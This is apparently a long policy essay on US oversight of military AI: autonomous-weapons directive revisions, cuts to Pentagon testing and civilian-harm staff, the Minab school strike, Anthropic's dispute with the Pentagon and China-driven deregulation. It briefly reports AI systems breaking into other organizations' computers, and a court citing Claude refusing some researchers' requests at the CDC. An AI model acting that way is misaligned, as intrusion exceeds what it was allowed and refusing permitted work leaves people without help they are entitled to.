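Officials were still revising the new directive after its September 3 deadline, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post. That month, the US and Russia spent about 15 hours on the last day of UN talks in Geneva pressing for changes to a draft agreement on autonomous weapons. They removed provisions including one that required a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack. The administration seems unlikely to add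 this requirement to its own directive after opposing it in Geneva.

Some critics want a narrower revision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters because reclassifying a drone from autonomous to semi-autonomous would exempt it from the senior review without any change to the drone itself.

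Trump's memorandum also calls for a classified annex. It may contain only technical details that would help an enemy. But if officials put limits on the use of AI in the annex, the public will know as little about those limits as it does about the PLA's secret rules.

### The offices that have lost staff

The directive relies on testers, lawyers and investigators, and the administration has removed many of them:

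- On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful, because Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors.
- In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. In September he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.
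- In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing, meaning tests under combat conditions, from 94 people to 46. He said it had redundant functions and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.
- In 2025 the Pentagon also dismantled most of its program for preventing and investigating harm to civilians. ProPublica reported that about 200 people had worked on it and that the cuts removed around 90 percent of the effort. Congress had written the program's main center into law, so the Pentagon could not simply abolish it.

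The operational test office decides whether the test plans for major programs are good enough and can order more tests when a weapon's software changes. Because AI software changes often, the office's work is likely to grow as the Pentagon buys more autonomous weapons. With half the staff, it will have to examine fewer weapons or spend less time on each.

A smaller office that promotes the responsible use of AI is also understaffed. It had filled three of its 10 authorized posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), a Military Times article on a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency. By April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to comply with that plan, so part of the directive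 depends on unfinished work. The neglect predates Trump's second term. The council that coordinates this work stopped meeting in late 2024, when Biden was still president, and resumed in August 2025.

The GAO also surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after troops started using it. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, which come from a memo and are not binding.

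### Faster reviews

Hegseth has also shortened some of the reviews that remain. A memo he signed on September 28, 2026, covers weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. One military service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change creates new risk. Commanders should consider the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon.

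Parts of the memo are sensible, because repeating the same test rarely finds anything new and slow approval can leave troops defenseless against drones. But the memo makes it harder to refuse a request than to approve one. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force created to speed up defenses against drones. Many of these weapons are exempt from the senior review because they defend bases against objects such as drones, so the legal and safety reviews are among the few checks left on them.

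Despite its push for speed, the Pentagon has also added at least one safeguard. Since September 8, 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-written change to software that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which AI models they used, which makes it easier to trace a fault.

### What Congress can do

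Congress controls the Pentagon's budget, can write limits into law and can refuse to confirm commanders. In recent defense acts, Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Because the directive is policy rather than law, the defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

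The defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 would be the obvious place for Congress to set firmer limits. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026, but the Senate has not taken up its own since a vote to begin debate failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff members are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one by January 3, 2027, both bills will expire, and the new Democratic majorities will write the next one.

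One provision in the Senate version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. There is good reason to involve military users in testing, because they know best what a weapon has to do in battle, but a command whose purpose is to field autonomous weapons quickly would have a strong incentive to judge them ready for use.

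Individual members of Congress can question the Pentagon but cannot force it to give useful answers. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the new directive would balance speed with the danger that an enemy could trick autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. Mark Kelly, Arizona's other Democratic senator, introduced two bills on military AI the same month. Like all pending bills, they expire on January 3 unless Congress passes them.

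Congress has also weakened its own control over military spending. In 2025 it gave the Pentagon $152.4 billion outside the normal yearly budget, and by the end of September 2026 the Pentagon had committed $148.5 billion of it. Lawmakers have little chance to attach new conditions to money already committed. For regular spending, a stopgap law bars most new programs until December 11, so Congress is delaying some weapons only because it has not agreed on a budget.

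The election could make oversight more active. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has called oversight his party's top priority on the committee and wants senior officials to testify in public more often. The committee can summon officials and demand documents, but Trump could veto any new limits that Congress passes.

### The 2026 AI strategy and Autonomous Warfare Command

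In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth promises to turn the Pentagon into "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted by KJZZ. He describes military AI as a race in which speed wins. He tells officials to make new AI models available within 30 days of their public release, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law, including much of the Pentagon's own policy on testing.

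On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead, to supply drones and robots to all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets a January 7 deadline for sending Trump a candidate for commander and schedules the command to begin operating on October 1, 2027.

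Sources disagree about how much the Pentagon needs Congress to create the new command. Vincent writes that it requires a law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law, though he must notify Congress within 60 days, and that only the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. According to the November memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The Senate must still confirm the commander, and if the Pentagon waits until its January deadline, the nominee will face a Democratic majority.

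The Army wants the change to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028, according to its October 1 guidance. Any of these that select and attack targets by themselves would need the senior review, unless officials exempt them or grant waivers. Senior officials could then have to review far more weapons than they did in the review's first years.

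### Whether China drove the changes

Trump's memorandum never names China, although one would expect officials to do so when explaining these changes if rivalry with China had caused them. It says that unnamed competitors, probably including China, use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as part of a wider effort to keep the US technologically dominant over China.

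Hegseth gave other reasons for the new command, saying that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures and that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, mentions China only in its own discussion of AI risks and devotes more space to Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. The mission statement in the November memo does not name an enemy either.

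The clearest evidence that competition with China has sped up American weapons development is the Biden administration's Replicator drone program. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the program would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Fear of China led the Pentagon to hurry, but it kept the senior review required by Directive 3000.09, the current version of which Hicks had approved in January 2023.

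The cuts to oversight seem to have more to do with American politics than with China. Hegseth had criticized military lawyers for years, mainly over how they limited troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he justified the cuts to the test office as a way to save money. China may have made such cuts easier to defend, but better relations with Beijing would probably not bring the testers back. The administration could restore the test office's staff without an agreement with China, and Congress could require it to.

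### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Trump at first blamed Iran. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had been aiming at a neighboring Iranian military base, using old intelligence that showed the school building as part of it.

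People suspected that AI was involved because US forces were using Maven, the targeting software that Google once worked on. Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth whether AI had helped select the school as a target. In June, court filings showed that the version of Maven that troops used against Iran included a model from xAI. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system had supported attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

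Officials told the Times that human error was more likely than a fault in new technology. AI could still have contributed, because software that draws on an outdated database will repeat the database's mistakes, and a military that attacks so many targets so quickly has less time to notice them. But there is no public proof that AI was used to select the school as a target, and the same error could have happened with paper files.

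Directive 3000.09, the rule most people associate with military AI, would not have required a senior review in either case. It applies only to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software like Maven that only recommends targets. Even if Maven did count as part of a weapon, that weapon would be semi-autonomous, and so exempt from the review, as long as people made the final choice. The directive therefore does little to restrain Maven, which is one of the military's most widely used AI systems.

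The civilian harm program was more relevant, because its staff helped commanders identify places such as schools before an attack and learn from mistakes afterward. A full staff could have saved the school only if the program's experts had noticed that the data was old and planners had listened to them.

The US system fairly quickly revealed who was responsible for the strike, though the public learned of the inquiry's finding through the press. An earlier case suggests that punishment is less likely. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until the New York Times investigated, then admitted it was a mistake. An Air Force inspector general found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

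### Secret programs and opaque software

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who worked as a national security lawyer in Biden's White House, argues that secrecy and AI together threaten democratic oversight. The first black box is secrecy. Voters cannot see most national security decisions, so they rely on others to check them, such as members of Congress, inspectors general and government lawyers. The second is AI software, which often reaches its conclusions in ways that even its developers cannot explain. Deeks's concern is that the people with access to secret decisions may be unable to tell how the AI used in them reached its conclusions.

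Reporters, members of Congress and military lawyers may be unable to check the military's use of AI because they don't know about a tool or can't evaluate its output. Suppose a targeting tool marks a truck as a missile launcher. A reporter will probably never learn that the tool exists. A member of an intelligence committee may know about it but have no staff who can evaluate it. The military lawyer who reviews the strike can ask why the software marked the truck, but may get only a confidence score and could approve the strike without knowing the reason.

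The usual reply is that internal review can still work, because testers can measure how often software is wrong without knowing how it reaches its answers. If a tool mistakes 30 of 1,000 ordinary trucks for launchers in a realistic test, a commander can require a second source to confirm a target before attacking. Pentagon staff have the security clearances to run such tests, and Directive 3000.09 requires the technology in weapons to be auditable and explainable to the people who work with it.

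Internal review is a good answer to the problem of opaque software, but it depends on having enough testers who are free to report bad results. Halving the test office and firing lawyers for being roadblocks both weaken it. Even without these cuts, internal review would provide accountability only to superiors. A defense secretary can ignore a bad test result and keep it secret, much as the PLA's leaders can.

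The GAO's survey shows that outsiders can still learn something about how the Pentagon builds AI. The GAO questioned officials about 10 projects and published the results without revealing military secrets. But it can only make recommendations, and its findings relied largely on officials' accounts of their own work.

Deeks wants Congress to pass a law for the riskiest uses of AI in national security, similar to the covert action law, which requires the president to approve each operation personally and inform the intelligence committees, usually in secret. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would give Congress a chance to object before troops used them, though the committees would need more technical staff to know when to object. It would also be harder to undo than Directive 3000.09, because a president could not repeal it alone. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be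 involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but a promise to Beijing would not have the same force at home as a law.

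## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift the last two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration barred it from all government work. The company sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other. The case shows that an American company can refuse a military demand and challenge the government in court, but may still lose government work.

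### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but never for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic relied on the contract to enforce these limits because it could neither see how the Pentagon used the models nor shut them off. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

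That fall Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Common Dreams. These were the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. But the law does not clearly forbid either. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations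 without a warrant. Powerful AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Directive 3000.09 also permits autonomous weapons. "All lawful uses" would therefore have covered some of what Parnell said the Pentagon did not want.

Anthropic objected to two uses of its models, for different reasons. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but said today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but says the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

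### From contract talks to a ban

From December 2025, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Both sides also argued in public. In February Axios reported that US forces had used Claude during their intervention in Venezuela. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that the court record does not name. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

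Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing industry for national defense, to force it to provide the model without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying the threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

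At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

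Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On March 5 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### OpenAI's replacement deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The company then published part of the contract, which worked as follows:

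- The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes.
- The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.
- Any handling of Americans' private information had to comply with existing law.
- OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, and staff with security clearances would stay involved.

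Critics said these terms mostly repeated rules the Pentagon already had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In early March he announced new wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data the government had bought. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further agreement before using the models.

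The revised deal came close to Anthropic's position on surveillance, since it covered the purchased data Amodei had warned about. But its use of the word "intentional" still left room for data the government collected by accident. OpenAI got much less on weapons, because its clause applied only where existing rules already required human control. Before the revision, Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

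### What a supply chain risk designation does

In 2010 Congress worried that a global technology industry would let enemies plant flaws in military systems, so it allowed the defense secretary to exclude risky suppliers from sensitive systems without the hearing that contractors normally get. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Amodei said the government had never applied it to an American company before Anthropic.

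Hegseth used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | 2018 law (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | March 26: Judge Rita Lin blocks the designation | April 8: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
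| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

In the same case, Lin also blocked Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. She never required the Pentagon to buy Claude. In March, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026).

That would not have been quite enough for the Pentagon, because other contractors build Claude into the products they sell to it. A designation also lets the Pentagon exclude a company from those contractors' work on Pentagon systems, but it gave Hegseth no power over the contractors' other business.

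### Whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for criticizing it, a practice lawyers call retaliation. Suppose a city stops hiring a caterer who has complained about the mayor. If the complaint was a substantial reason for the decision, the city has to show it would have dropped the caterer anyway, for example because the food was bad.

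The Pentagon's lawyers argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that the Pentagon could not show this. Its only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had also worked under the same two limits for two years without calling them a security risk.

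Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, which claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company showed that it had no access to models already in use, and the government did not dispute this.

The appeals court in Washington disagreed about the motive. Its majority found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures as harmless error.

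The courts differed partly because they had to judge different things. A contract dispute over weapons could explain why the Pentagon would exclude a supplier from military systems, but it hardly explains why the agency that oversees housing finance had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated work. Lin's finding is therefore most convincing on the wider bans. Given Michael's memo, however, Anthropic's public statements probably played some part in the narrower designation too.

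### Why courts defer on national security

Judges usually defer to the government on military questions. They have less information than commanders do, and voters cannot hold them responsible for a lost battle. The government can still lose in court, but deference makes its mistaken decisions harder to overturn.

In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation. It did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm it could not recover from. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war.

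In September the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favor, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority pointed out that Claude had refused some researchers' requests at one agency, and that people could die if a model did that in battle, whatever its developer had intended. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use. The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

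The majority's concern about training was reasonable, because training can shape how a model behaves long after delivery. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and it conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The refusals also involved the ordinary commercial version, used at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

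The judges split only partly along party lines. Trump had appointed the two in the majority and Joe Biden had appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, had appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. Henderson argued that the 2018 law, like the older one, required malicious intent.

Lin did not think deference settled the matter, and quoted a Supreme Court ruling that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". At a hearing, she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

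### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president's party. A commander under attack also cannot wait for a supplier's answer, yet Michael claimed that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

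An earlier case shows why such limits worry military officials. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to the area around Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on Russian ships. Anthropic's limits may appeal to people who fear surveillance, but another company could restrict military use of its technology to protect its sales in China during a war over Taiwan.

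Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to decide what it would sell, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the appeals court hearing in May, its lawyer said the government could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also had technical grounds for one of its limits, since it knows better than most customers how its models fail.

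Closing a gap in surveillance law is still Congress's job, and a company that does so through contract terms has no mandate from voters. Anthropic can answer that Congress had not acted and that refusing to sell a product is not the same as governing. That answer is stronger when the military has other suppliers. OpenAI was ready to supply the military within hours, so Anthropic's refusal did not give it a veto over military policy. If only one company had a model the military needed, its terms would come much closer to a veto.

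Hegseth's argument supports changing suppliers, but not ordering unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. It is also weaker where the law leaves the decision to him. For autonomous weapons, what "all lawful uses" covers depends partly on Directive 3000.09, which he can rewrite.

Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the publicity suggested. When asked in June about the strike on the school in Minab, Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part, but that if it had, this would not have crossed the company's red lines.

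### The part China played

Anthropic used competition with China to show that it was not hostile to the military. Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had pushed for tighter chip controls. After the ban, he told CBS News that the United States had to defend itself against "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia" (Fortune, 2026). He also opposed mass surveillance at home for the same reason he feared an authoritarian lead in AI.

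The government barely used the China argument in this dispute. The official reasons that Lin quoted do not mention China, and neither does the appeals court's April order, which was based on the ongoing war. Hegseth's January strategy, the source of the demand for "any lawful use", did describe military AI as a race, but his attacks on Anthropic were about who commands the military.

If beating China had been the main concern, both sides would have had good reason to settle. The ban meant the Pentagon lost access to one of the leading American models, and Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin thought this showed that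 officials did not really fear sabotage. It is also possible that they distrusted the company while needing its technology, which would be a reason to look for other suppliers but not to ban Anthropic from the whole government.

### What the courts and the press achieved

Lin first blocked the bans 27 days after Trump announced them. The lawsuit also made public Michael's memo and his friendly email of March 4, which might otherwise have stayed private. Reporters had covered the negotiations since January, so the government could not punish Anthropic quietly. Former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google supported the company in court. The docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists only one outside brief supporting the Pentagon.

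The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from Maven, its targeting software. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's ruling protects the company's other government and private business.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon. It told Lin that the full ban might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but its chatbot rose to second place in the app store after the refusal. The government also cited reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring. A small supplier that depended on the Pentagon might have gone bankrupt or given in before a judge ruled.

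The September decision could also make it riskier for other companies to refuse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the 2018 law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A company that asks for a limit on surveillance would then risk losing both its own contract and its work for other defense contractors. Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for the two purposes Anthropic refused, and Congress has not decided either.

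### Chinese companies in a similar position

There is no well-known case of a Chinese AI company publicly refusing the PLA's terms and challenging the consequences in court. The closest parallel comes from finance. In 2020, Ant Group's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing Chinese regulators of stifling innovation. Less than two weeks later, they halted Ant's share sale. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only reason for the halt. But no Chinese judge examined the regulators' motives the way Lin examined Hegseth's.

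Chinese companies have had more success against the Pentagon. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded an American judge to block its designation as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon then dropped the designation. In August 2026 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the same label had deprived Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, of an interest that the Constitution protects. Nine days later, Lin cited that decision in ruling for Anthropic.

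## Whether rivalry with China has weakened US rules on frontier AI

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has removed some safeguards on frontier AI and tried to stop states from adding others, often citing competition with China. OpenAI and Anthropic also weakened some of their safety promises, but they cited other AI developers, and their closest competitors are American. Both companies then paused some of their work in 2026 after their AI systems broke into other organizations' computers.

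Officials may publicly cite rivalry with China as the reason for a change that had other causes. If the rivalry did cause the change, the change probably would not have happened without it. To judge this, it helps to know whether officials already wanted the change for other reasons and whether they treated China as a threat in their other decisions.

### The repeal of Biden's AI order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe their plans, how they protected the model's parameters and what their safety tests had found. They did not need permission to train or release the model.

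Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to undo actions taken under it that stood in the way of a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Abiri notes that the White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to "American technological leadership".

Party politics explains the repeal of Biden's AI order better than rivalry with China does. The Republican Party promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump's own order of January 23 does not name China. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that alarmed Washington that winter, cannot have been the reason for the repeal because it came out the same day.

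Biden and Trump agreed that the United States had to lead China in AI but drew opposite conclusions about safeguards. In his farewell address, five days before the repeal, Biden said that America, not China, must lead in AI and warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards.

The repeal ended the reporting requirement but not government testing. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and American companies kept voluntarily giving it models to test.

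### The AI Action Plan

Before writing its AI Action Plan, the White House asked companies what they wanted. Abiri quotes their answers from March 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state AI rules could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models.

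*Winning the Race*, the plan published in July 2025, presents China as the rival throughout. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money for AI, and to limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under Biden, to check whether they "unduly burden AI innovation".

But the plan also directed CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, and called for research into how AI systems reach their answers and how to control them. It called for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers, so that nobody could easily order the parts of a dangerous virus. The plan evidently treated some safeguards as compatible with a race. The safeguards it attacked were mostly those that companies had complained about, which suggests that lobbying affected the choice.

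### The veto of California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused severe harm.

Opponents used the China argument against the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention China when he vetoed it on September 29. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation in California, where most of the leading AI companies were based. OpenAI had warned that the bill would drive engineers out of the state, so Newsom had reason to fear losing business to other states as well as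 to China.

### The attempts to override state laws

With no federal law on frontier AI, states have done most of the legislating. Republicans in Washington have tried several times to stop them:

- On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214 that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recalls.
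- On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money.
- On February 12, 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
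- On March 20 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
- On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws, including Colorado's.

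Supporters of the moratorium said that without it the US would lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Trump's December order also describes a race with "adversaries".

The Republican-controlled Senate still rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. Republican governors objected to losing power over their own laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee dropped a compromise with Cruz because she feared it would weaken laws protecting children and musicians. Nearly every senator put those concerns ahead of the danger of falling behind China, at least once it was clear the moratorium would fail.

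Three days before he signed the December order, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Those chips would help China far more directly than a safety report filed with California would. The administration argued that letting China buy some American technology would make it dependent on that technology. Even so, the decision makes it hard to believe that fear of China was the main reason for fighting state laws.

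Companies also have a reason unrelated to China to oppose state laws, since they would rather follow one set of rules. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. He complains that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates, based on its own assumptions, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly by raising tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster.

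So far the campaign has done more to discourage new laws than to overturn existing ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, an objection that Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, has made at every step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Fiefia's voters did not seem to mind his dispute with the White House. In June he won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce his bill.

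### OpenAI's clause about rivals

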